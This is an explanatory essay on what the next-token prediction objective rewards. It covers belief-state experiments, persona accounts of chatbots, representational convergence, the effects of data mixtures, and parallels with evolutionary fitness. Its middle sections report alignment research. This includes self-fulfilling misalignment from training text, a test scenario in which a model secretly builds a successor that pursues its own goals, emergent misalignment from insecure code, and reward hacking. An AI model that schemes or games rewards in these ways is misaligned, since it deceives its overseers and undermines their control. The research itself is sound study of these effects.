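One of their examples is a generator that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and then a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, because a random 0 is always followed by another 0, so this 0 must have started a cycle. A reader who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a cycle. Both readers should give the next token a 50% chance of being 1, but they should expect different things after that. The first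 reader knows that a 0 will follow the random bit. The second will know what follows the next token only if that token is a 0, in which case a 1 must come after it.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of a generator that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. A model predicting only one token ahead could treat "01" and "10" alike, but it needs to distinguish them to predict the tokens after that. To check whether the transformer kept such distinctions, the researchers used linear regression to read the ideal belief states from its activations. Distances between the belief states in the network closely matched the theoretical distances ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Differences in the next-token probabilities accounted for the network's distances much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31).

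These networks had trained only on that one generator. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six open language models trained on ordinary data. The researchers showed each language model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By that point, the researchers could read the ideal belief states from the activations, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the generator and language model.

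They also replaced the belief state in a model's activations with one from a different sequence. The model's predictions shifted to fit the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the belief state, although changing it also changes the next-token probabilities that follow from it, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The generators were also fairly predictable and were chosen for their distinctive belief states.

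Xie and colleagues' small networks failed on prompts from generators outside the training mixture, but these larger models learned unfamiliar generators from the prompt alone. The sources a model can infer from a prompt are therefore not limited to those in its training data.

Ordinary language is harder to test, because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for similar structures in Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidates. Position within the structure helped with prediction more than any single feature did in only three or four of them, depending on the test, and the paper calls this preliminary evidence. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success on artificial sequences doesn't show that models track beliefs in natural language. It proposes having one model write ordinary-looking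 text while researchers secretly steer it between eight themes, so that the hidden state is known.

### Characters and the model behind them

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, apply the same idea to chatbots. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators. A simulator in this sense is like the laws of physics, which govern how people behave without sharing anyone's aims.

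Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from surprising effects of later training. Training a model to put security flaws in code can make it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect if the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code. They explain the difference by what each example implies about the code's author, who may well be malicious if nobody asked for the flaws but is following instructions if the user requested them.

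It is unclear whether characters explain all of a chatbot's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model is an alien creature that has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism learned in later training might select whichever character best served some purpose, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters shared it.

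One of their experiments shows why it matters which stage of training a claim is about. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result. Claude completed it with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained model that Claude was built from typically gave the two results about equal probability, as a good predictor of coin tosses should. The preference therefore came from later training, and it affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

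Anthropic also doubts that the account will hold as later training becomes longer and more intensive, because the model learns the characters in pretraining. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when later training grew substantially.

### One predictor with a task of its own

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that a model trained to predict human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it and can be much harder. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.)

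Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write an entry, a program might choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and print 8,633, 89 and 97. To predict the 89 that follows 8,633, a model has to factor 8,633. If the primes have a thousand digits each, multiplying them is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product, even though a model that could do so would have a lower loss.

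The same difference occurs in more ordinary text. A scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, whereas a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict token by token. People make mistakes without trying to, but a model has to predict which mistake a particular person will make, and it may need to compute the right answer as well.

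Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a model is a collection of imitation humans plus a small part that chooses between them. A person can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without being mostly like flint. Likewise, a system that predicts people need not work like a person, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if it did.

The belief-state experiments support part of this argument. The generator with two random digits has five internal states and is always in exactly one of them. An ideal predictor of its output needs 36 belief states because it has to represent its uncertainty about which state the generator is in. Similarly, a predictor of Andreas's encyclopedia has to infer who is writing an article, which the A-type author already knows.

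Yudkowsky goes further and says that the model's task is harder than being a human. That depends on how well each task has to be done, and it is misleading to compare perfect performance on one with ordinary performance on the other. Human brains also predict their next sensory input, a parallel that the blogger Scott Alexander draws in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Perfectly predicting everything a person will see could require as much understanding as perfectly predicting the internet.

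The narrower claim survives this objection. The loss keeps falling as predictions improve, even after they become as good as a human's. But this concerns what the loss rewards, and a real model may fall far short of it. It also doesn't settle how a model works inside. According to Marks and colleagues, models represent the Assistant with many of the same internal features they use for human and fictional characters, which suggests that at least some of their machinery is organised around people. A predictor can have such machinery without being a person, much as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without being a murderer.

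### Many sources and one score

As with domains, one loss can cover many sources and still be a single objective. A developer could also use two objectives with a single source, for example by training a model on one author's letters and scoring it separately for accuracy and brevity.

Even the number of sources depends on how we describe them. If one program replaced the encyclopedia's committee and picked an A, B or O setting at random before each article, it would produce articles with exactly the same probabilities as the committee. No amount of text could show which of them wrote the encyclopedia. The ideal predictions and the loss would also be the same whether we described the source as three authors or as one program with three settings.

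A predictor's beliefs are less arbitrary than the count of sources. Before the final statement of a ten-statement article appears, an ideal reader could hold any of 20 beliefs about the author: one at the start, nine after one to nine statements from list A alone, nine more for list B alone, and certainty that the author is O-type once statements from both lists have appeared. The reader needs all 20 whether the author is a committee or a program.

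The variety of writers matters more when "a single objective" means one goal. An advertiser wants a sale, a dissatisfied customer wants a refund, and a program that prints error messages has no aim. The loss rewards a model for predicting the text from all three, but not for making the sale or getting the refund, so no one writer's aim describes what earns a low loss. A model that turned every complaint into an advertisement would have a high loss on complaints. The model's goal can be stated as "give the next token a high probability", but what that requires in a particular passage depends on who or what produced the passage.

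## Do models trained on different mixtures end up different?

Models trained on different mixtures learn much in common, but they give different probabilities to the same text and can make different choices in the same situation. The evidence for convergence comes mainly from how networks represent their inputs, and these representations partly agree. It is less clear whether the models' behavior converges. A small amount of added training text can change behavior a great deal, and later training can shrink or erase the change.

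The next-token loss is incomplete as an objective because it doesn't specify the mixture weights. If every reasonable choice of weights led to much the same model, this omission would have few practical consequences.

### The case for convergence

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input, and it treats two inputs as similar when their lists are similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that the representations of different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the same events.

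Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution available, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. If the first reason is right, more varied training text makes models more alike, because fewer representations work well for predicting recipes, court rulings and Python code than for predicting recipes alone.

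To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images that the vision model treated as most similar. They then listed the ten captions that the language model treated as most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the listed images. Language models that were better at predicting web text agreed more with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of between one and two matches out of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

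They also prove that some networks would converge in an idealised world. Suppose a network has to tell pairs of things that occur together from pairs drawn at random. It does best when the similarity of $a$ and $b$ in its representation equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measure is high when two things occur together more often than they would by chance, given their separate frequencies. If images and text record the same events one-to-one, the frequencies are the same in both, and so is the best representation.

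The proof doesn't carry over to different mixtures, because reweighting domains changes the frequencies. Suppose "python" appears in 1% of passages about nature, half the time with "snake", and "snake" appears in 2% of them. In passages about code, "python" appears 10% of the time and "snake" never appears. With equal weights, the PMI of the two words is 1.5. With 90% nature writing, it is 2.6, so the ideal network would treat the words as more closely related.

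"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" notes that two models can't converge fully if their data contain different information. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper also says that systems built for one narrow purpose probably won't converge with others.

### How much do representations agree?

Larger networks can look more alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Some similarity scores rise when networks use more numbers to represent each input, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

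To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, repeated the comparison, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that uses the distances between all the inputs, but stayed at about 0.85 for the shared-neighbour score. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to one another, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall layout.

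Agreement on neighbours also depends on the number of inputs to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool from 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 15 million, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A photograph of a car may have only a few other cars to match in a small pool, but with more to choose from, a vision model might pick out cars in the same pose while a language model picks out captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models still agreed with each other as the pool grew. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that models of images and models of text share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that the score rises with stronger language models, but that this rise levels off among recent ones.

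Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Looking at ten neighbours in a pool of millions tests much finer distinctions than looking at ten in a pool of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool. Shi and colleagues also attribute the weakened trend in overall layout to the correction for picking the best layer. When they compared fixed layers, similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

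*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for a middle position by comparing the networks' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest total length of links. It finds that these trees converge too. But every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculate that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours.

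*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference that networks have found the one true structure of the world if they agree. Even complete agreement would not show this, since two language models might agree because they trained on many of the same web pages.

Two mixtures of English web text have much more in common than images and captions do, so models trained on them should have more similar representations than these scores suggest. But similar representations don't guarantee similar predictions. Two models could both represent "mat" and "bench" as closely related words, yet after "The cat sat on the", one could predict "mat" and the other "bench". The next step is therefore to compare the models' losses.

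### Same data, same curve

As a model trains, its losses on different kinds of text usually fall together. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted one loss against another for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The points for each training dataset followed a curve of the form

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

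Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are a model's losses on texts $x$ and $y$. The constants $E_x$ and $E_y$ are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on that dataset could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. Larger models and longer training moved the points further along the same curve, while changing the training data moved them to a different curve.

Changing the type of network made little difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The table shows losses for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. The last two columns show the loss on only the correct answers to test questions.

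| Training data | Network | Pile text | Educational web pages | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Educational web pages | Llama | 3.89 | 2.90 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Educational web pages | Mamba | 4.02 | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus | Llama | 4.05 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
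| Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus | Mamba | 4.13 | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

Training Llama on the Pile instead of educational pages lowered its loss on Pile text by 1.14 and doubled its loss on MMLU answers. Swapping Llama for Mamba changed each loss in the table by at most 0.3, and usually by much less. The cleaned web corpus gave the best results on the common-sense test HellaSwag and the worst on MMLU.

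This is evidence that models converge when trained on the same data and diverge otherwise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different networks may learn very similar representations from the same text, though they didn't test this. Their models were small, but the curves didn't shift with model size across the range they tried, so more scale alone seems unlikely to bring the curves together.

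The datasets in the table differ in sources and filtering as well as proportions. Removing duplicates from the Pile changes little except how often documents repeat, and it shifted the curve only slightly.

### How far do the weights move a model?

A more direct way to compare two models is to look at the probabilities they give to the same passages. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) does this with 10,000 passages from the Pile and estimates the divergence between models in bits per byte.

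Models that differed only in random choices during training were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Models of different sizes from the same family were 0.15 to 1.7 apart, and the median distance between randomly chosen pairs from a large collection of public models was 2.2. The public models differ in architecture, size and later training as well as data, so this median doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture.

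*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the domain weights. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on two versions of the Pile. They quadrupled the weight of code-related domains in one version, bringing them to 76% of the mixture, and the weight of biomedical text in the other, bringing it to 93%. For each version, they trained two models on separate samples of text.

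They then drew a map on which models that give similar probabilities to the passages lie close together. Two models trained on the same mixture followed nearly the same path across the map, while models trained on different mixtures moved far apart. The contrast is large, although the mixtures were extreme and a flat map can distort distances.

The researchers also used the weights to steer a model towards a chosen target. Their rule has much the same form as DoReMi's, with the target in place of the reference model, so it gives more weight to the domains where the target's predictions are better than the model's by the widest margin.

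In one test, the target was a model trained on the mixture with 76% code. A new model trained on the Pile's ordinary weights ended 4.93 bits per byte from the target, one trained on the chosen weights ended 3.42 away, and one trained directly on the target's probabilities ended 2.65 away.

The estimated divergences behave like squared distances, so these figures also imply a divergence of at least $(\sqrt{4.93} - \sqrt{3.42})^2$, or about 0.14 bits per byte, between the first two models. The true figure is probably higher, but even this minimum is more than the 0.1 that Kishino and colleagues found between random repeats of a somewhat larger model.

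### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Models that predict the Pile differently might still behave alike once they act as a helpful assistant. The most direct test of this is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a model learns to behave badly from training on text about AI systems that behave badly. The paper calls this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where a misaligned AI is one with goals its makers did not intend. The web contains plenty of text about AI behaving badly, including science fiction and papers by safety researchers.

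The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The baseline trained on the unfiltered text. For the second model, the researchers removed pages that discussed AI or described villainous machines, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other documents to replace them. The third and fourth models trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents described AI systems choosing a misaligned action, and the other's described them choosing an aligned one.

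Other language models wrote the documents as news articles, research papers, stories, lecture transcripts and other kinds of text. Tice and colleagues then tested the four models with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One question puts the model in charge of designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the official goals or secretly pursue the model's own. The prompt describes the model as an AI assistant. The researchers asked every question in eight formats to make sure that the wording and order of the options weren't determining the answers.

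The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
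| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a very large effect, and it was just as large on situations they didn't cover. Memorising answers to particular scenarios can't explain that. The questions about covered and uncovered situations may still have had a lot in common, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of them in the same form.

The misaligned documents had a much smaller effect. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, so neither the baseline's 45% nor the 51% shows much of a preference for misaligned actions. An average near 50% could also hide strong but opposite preferences on different questions. The results are therefore better evidence that text about good behaviour can improve a model's choices than that text about bad behaviour makes them worse.

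### Why was the effect so uneven?

The mathematics of mixtures explains part of the result. The mixture weights stop affecting the model's predictions when the context identifies the source of a text, but "You are an AI assistant" identifies very little, so the model has to rely on how AI systems usually behave in its training text. A document type that makes up 1% of all the text can be most of the text on a narrow subject like this one.

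Suppose that 0.25% of the ordinary text showed AI systems facing choices like these, and that they chose badly in 45% of cases. If a model simply averaged over its training text, adding another 1% in which AI systems always chose well would reduce its share of bad choices to 9%, as in the experiment. Adding 1% in which they always chose badly would raise it to 89%, but the model trained on those documents reached only 51%. The 0.25% is invented, but no single value fits both results, so the models were doing more than averaging over all the text about AI in their training data.

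Tice and colleagues note that the aligned documents often show an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, which may teach a model how to handle such a decision. They say this is why adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, since the filtered model had been trained on almost no text about these situations. This doesn't explain why the misaligned documents had so little effect. Perhaps the model learned to treat the misaligned AIs as different characters from the assistant in the prompt, which would be consistent with persona accounts, but the experiment didn't test that.

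### What survives later training?

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned examples did so 9% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

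The model with misaligned examples now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. But when they added the misaligned documents only towards the end of pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices survived later training. The same kind of text can therefore leave a model better or worse than the baseline, depending on when it is added.

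The aligned documents also worked when added late in pretraining. After later training, the model made a misaligned choice 13% of the time if the documents had been added throughout pretraining, and 15% if a tenth as many had been added in a brief extra stage at the end. The documents slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of ability, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

These results come from one training run per mixture, so nobody knows how much they would vary between runs. The eight question formats show only that the answers didn't depend on wording. The models also just chose between two described actions, which is much simpler than carrying out a long task with real tools. Models of this size can't do such tasks well. The aligned documents didn't protect models against emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow from training on insecure code.

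### Related experiments

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried a similar method with a different value. They trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, on about 3,000 artificial documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. Many were written as reports from institutions that treated animal welfare as part of doing a job well. None of the documents told the model directly to care about animals. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions with compassionate answers.

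Both models answered 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with fictional species. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on answers scored 40%. Training on the documents also made the model more compassionate towards people.

The comparison favoured the model trained on the documents, which learned from 5.1 million tokens of relevant text, while the other learned from only 0.2 million. Another weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher grades to answers that used its own style of reasoning.

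The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained the models on 5,000 unrelated examples of instructions and responses. Yet Brazilek and Tidmarsh also list among their findings that the advantage survives ordinary later training, so the paper contradicts itself here. If the advantage did disappear, the result differs sharply from *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect survived training on millions of conversations. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues used much more artificial text. Their main experiment used about 5.5 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, and even the brief late version used 500 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have produced a shallower change.

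They cite another experiment that supports the general idea. Researchers trained models on documents describing language models as prone to reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). This made the models cheat more, and training on documents with the opposite claim made them cheat less.

Anthropic has reported similar effects in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Both kinds of text reduced misbehaviour. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

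Kutasov and colleagues, like Brazilek and Tidmarsh, started from existing models. Their results show that text about how an AI should behave can change what a trained model does, and that the form of the text matters. The results don't show how the same models would have turned out if Anthropic had pretrained them on a different mixture.

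## Is reproductive fitness a more unified target than text prediction?

Fitness is no more unified than next-token prediction, and in some respects it is less unified. Selection and pretraining both average success over varied conditions, and the result depends on how common each condition is. In one idealised case the two averages have the same formula. But pretraining combines its domains by a fixed rule, whereas the rule for combining habitats depends on how a species lives. A type's fitness can also depend on which other types are present.

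### The moths and the breeder

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, argues from cases like the peppered moth that evolution has no single target. Most peppered moths in England were light until factory soot blackened some cities. Birds then found light moths more easily, and dark ones became common. When the pollution fell, light moths took over again. Sotala argues that saying evolution selected for fitness all along hides these changes in what it selected for.

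In Sotala's view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. Sotala imagines a breeder who prefers light moths and starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light variant. The breeder mates all 36 moths that have two light copies, three quarters of the 48 that have one of each, and half of the 16 that have two dark copies. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light variant rises to 67.5%. Each light copy has then left 45 copies on average and each dark copy 32.5, which are the fitnesses of the two variants. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing. These fitnesses measure how much the breeder favours lightness, but it would be strange to say that the breeder is optimising for fitness.

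The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that the two cases differ in their causes. A breeder can choose a favourite colour at random, and that choice then determines fitness. In the sooty cities, the surroundings changed first and determined which colour helped a moth survive. The favoured colour kept changing, but it was always the one that helped moths survive and reproduce, so Gao thinks survival and reproduction are closer than any colour to what selection optimises.

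Another commenter described the changing target as a constant one. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection shifts from favouring long fur to favouring short fur, but it favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur" in both places. If the rule covered every circumstance, it would be an enormous set of instructions for maximising fitness. Next-token prediction can also be described as either a changing target or a constant one. Training rewards "mat" after one passage and "bench" after another, but it always rewards giving a high probability to whatever comes next.

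Gao's argument about constancy is more convincing, at least for the moths, because survival explains the changes in colour, which no particular colour can do. Sotala's point is stronger when it concerns completeness, because we can't predict the moths' colour from the fact that the fittest spread unless we also know about the soot and the birds.

### Averaging over habitats

Many species live in several habitats at once, and a trait that helps in one may do harm in another. The biologist Richard Levins introduced a graphical method for such cases in the 1960s, and *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2004) explains and extends it. Each possible type of organism is a point on a graph, with one axis showing its average number of offspring in the first habitat and the other axis showing the same for the second. Lines join points of equal fitness, and selection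 favours the type on the line of highest fitness.

Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 in its own habitat and 0.2 in the other, while a generalist scores 0.7 in both. If fitness is the average score, weighted by how common each habitat is, the two specialists and the generalist compare as follows.

| Share of habitat A | Specialist on A | Specialist on B | Generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
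| 62.5% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The generalist wins when the habitats are equally common, and a specialist wins once its habitat makes up more than 62.5% of the total. Habitat frequencies therefore act like mixture weights. Changing them tilts the lines of equal fitness on Levins's graph, which can change which type reaches the highest line.

Which type wins also depends on the shape of the trade-off. A generalist that scored only 0.5 in each habitat would never win, because one of the specialists averages at least 0.6 whatever the frequencies are. If a single type did best in both habitats, the frequencies would make no difference. Likewise, domain frequencies make no difference to an unlimited learner, because it can do best in every domain at once.

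The weighted average in the table is correct only for some ways of life. It assumes that the survivors from both habitats compete with one another for the same places in the next generation. In 1953 the statistician Howard Levene analysed a different case, in which each habitat has room for a fixed number of adults and individuals compete only with others in the same habitat. Kisdi (2001) gives the equation for two types. In each generation, a type's share of the population is multiplied by

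$$m = c\,\frac{w_1}{\bar{w}_1} + (1-c)\,\frac{w_2}{\bar{w}_2}$$

Here $c$ is the first habitat's share of the places, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the type's scores in the two habitats, and $\bar{w}_1$ and $\bar{w}_2$ are the current average scores there. A type gains by scoring higher than its neighbours, however high or low their scores are.

This gives rare types an advantage. When nearly everyone is a specialist on A, the average score in habitat B is 0.2, so a specialist on B does five times as well there as the A specialists. If the habitats are the same size, the number of B specialists grows by a factor of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.6 in a generation. Their advantage shrinks as they become more common, and both types persist. If these are the only types available, they can coexist as long as each habitat has at least a sixth of the places. When the difference between their scores is smaller,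 such as 1.0 against 0.9, the habitats must be almost the same size, with between about 47% and 53% of the places each.

*Live Where You Thrive* (Ravigné, Dieckmann and Olivieri, 2009) compares Levene's life cycle with others. Its example of competition across habitats is an aphid that spends the winter in soil or on poplar trees and the summer on lettuce roots. If crowding on the lettuce limits the aphid's numbers, aphids from both winter habitats compete for the same places, and the ordinary average applies.

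Habitats can also alternate in time, so that the whole population spends each year in either A or B. Growth then compounds from year to year, so the relevant average is the geometric mean of the yearly scores rather than the arithmetic mean (*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* sets out the rule). If 70% of years suit A, the specialist on A has a geometric mean of $1.0^{0.7} \times 0.2^{0.3}$, or 0.62, which is below the generalist's 0.70. The specialist would need about 78% of years to suit A to match the generalist.

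The next table keeps the scores from Levins's example and gives condition A a share of 70% throughout.

| How the conditions combine | Which types remain |
| --- | --- |
| Two places, with survivors competing together | Specialists on A only |
| Two places, with competition inside each | 28% specialists on A, 72% generalists |
| Good and bad years for everyone | Generalists only |

(Each individual here is born as one type and has offspring of the same type.)

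So what selection favours depends on where and when the organisms compete, as well as on the frequencies and all the scores. The next-token loss is more fully specified, because its formula already defines how to combine the domains and developers only have to choose the weights.

### Where growth and loss have the same formula

Fitness is most closely linked to text prediction when conditions vary from year to year and a single genotype can produce several types of offspring. Desert annual plants are an example. A seed that germinates in a drought dies without reproducing, so many species have seeds that sprout in different years, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging.

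Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, start with the extreme case in which each type survives only in its matching kind of year. Let $p_e$ be the frequency of years of kind $e$, and $x_e$ the share of offspring that a genotype makes into the matching type. Each matching individual leaves $d_e$ offspring. In a year of kind $e$, the lineage's numbers therefore multiply by $d_e x_e$. Over $N$ years, about $N p_e$ are of kind $e$, so the total growth is

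$$\prod_e (d_e x_e)^{N p_e}$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $N$ gives the growth rate per year:

$$g(x) = \sum_e p_e \ln d_e + \sum_e p_e \ln x_e$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the genotype's strategy. The second is minus a cross-entropy. If a forecaster gave each kind of year the probability $x_e$, its average loss would be $-\sum_e p_e \ln x_e$, which is the next-token loss with years in the place of tokens. Growth is thus a constant minus the loss, and it splits the way the loss does:

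$$g(x) = \sum_e p_e \ln d_e - H(p) - D(p \,\|\, x)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the growth a lineage loses because its environment is unpredictable, and no strategy can remove this loss. The divergence is the growth it loses by producing the types in the wrong proportions. The divergence is zero when $x = p$, so the lineage grows fastest if the share of each type equals the frequency of the kind of year it suits.

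Suppose 70% of years are wet, and a matching plant leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and 3.5 in a dry one.

| Share of wet-year type | Cross-entropy | Long-run growth per year | Expected growth in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | × 2.84 | × 2.98 |
| 70% | 0.61 | × 3.09 | × 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.76 | × 2.65 | × 4.52 |
| 100% | infinite | extinct | × 4.90 |

A genotype that produced only the wet-year type would have the best prospects for any single year, but the first drought would wipe it out. Producing 90% wet-year types is a less extreme error, but after 50 typical years, the lineage with 70% would still be about 2,200 times as large as the lineage with 90%.

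The numbers of offspring, 7 and 3.5, affect how fast the lineage grows but not which mix is best. If a matching plant left 35 offspring in dry years, the best share of the wet-year type would still be 70%. The result comes from a theory of gambling that John Kelly published in 1956. In that theory, gamblers who bet all their money on every race do best by dividing it among the horses in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, whatever the odds.

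Environmental cues play the same role as context in text prediction. If early rain makes a wet year more likely, a plant that responds to it can produce a better mix. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the gain in growth is at most the mutual information between cue and year, the amount by which the cue reduces the entropy. In the extreme case, the gain equals that amount. An earlier paper by Bergstrom and Lachmann gives an example. With ten equally likely environments and no cue, a lineage can match only a tenth of its members to the right one. A cue that rules out five of the environments provides one bit of information and doubles the number of survivors. A label naming a document's source lowers the ideal loss for the same reason.

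*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) describes a well-adapted population in this setting as having evolved an "internal model of the environment". The model consists of the proportions of the different types, so no individual plant has to represent the chance of rain, just as ancestral squirrels could hide nuts without any idea of winter.

### How far the link extends

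The exact rule of copying the frequencies of the years fails when mismatches aren't fatal, and few are. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues consider a wet-year type with 5 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years, and a dry-year type with 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. Each is equivalent to a bet spread over two imaginary types, one with 7 offspring in wet years and none in dry years, the other with none in wet years and 3.5 in dry years. The wet-year type acts like a bet of 5/7 on wet years and 2/7 on dry years, and the dry-year type acts like a bet of 1/7 on wet years and 6/7 on dry years.

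A mixture of the two types can have an effective bet on a wet year anywhere from 1/7 to 5/7. When the true frequency of wet years lies in that range, the best mixture makes the effective bet equal to it. If half of all years are wet, for example, the best mixture is 62.5% wet-year type. Outside that range, the genotype produces only one type and incurs an additional loss, which is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula therefore still holds, with effective bets in place of actual shares.

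Levene's model leads to a sum of the same form. The mix of 28% specialists and 72% generalists in the earlier example maximises $0.7 \ln \bar{w}_1 + 0.3 \ln \bar{w}_2$. If 70% of years suited A, a genotype that could produce both types would do best with the same mix.

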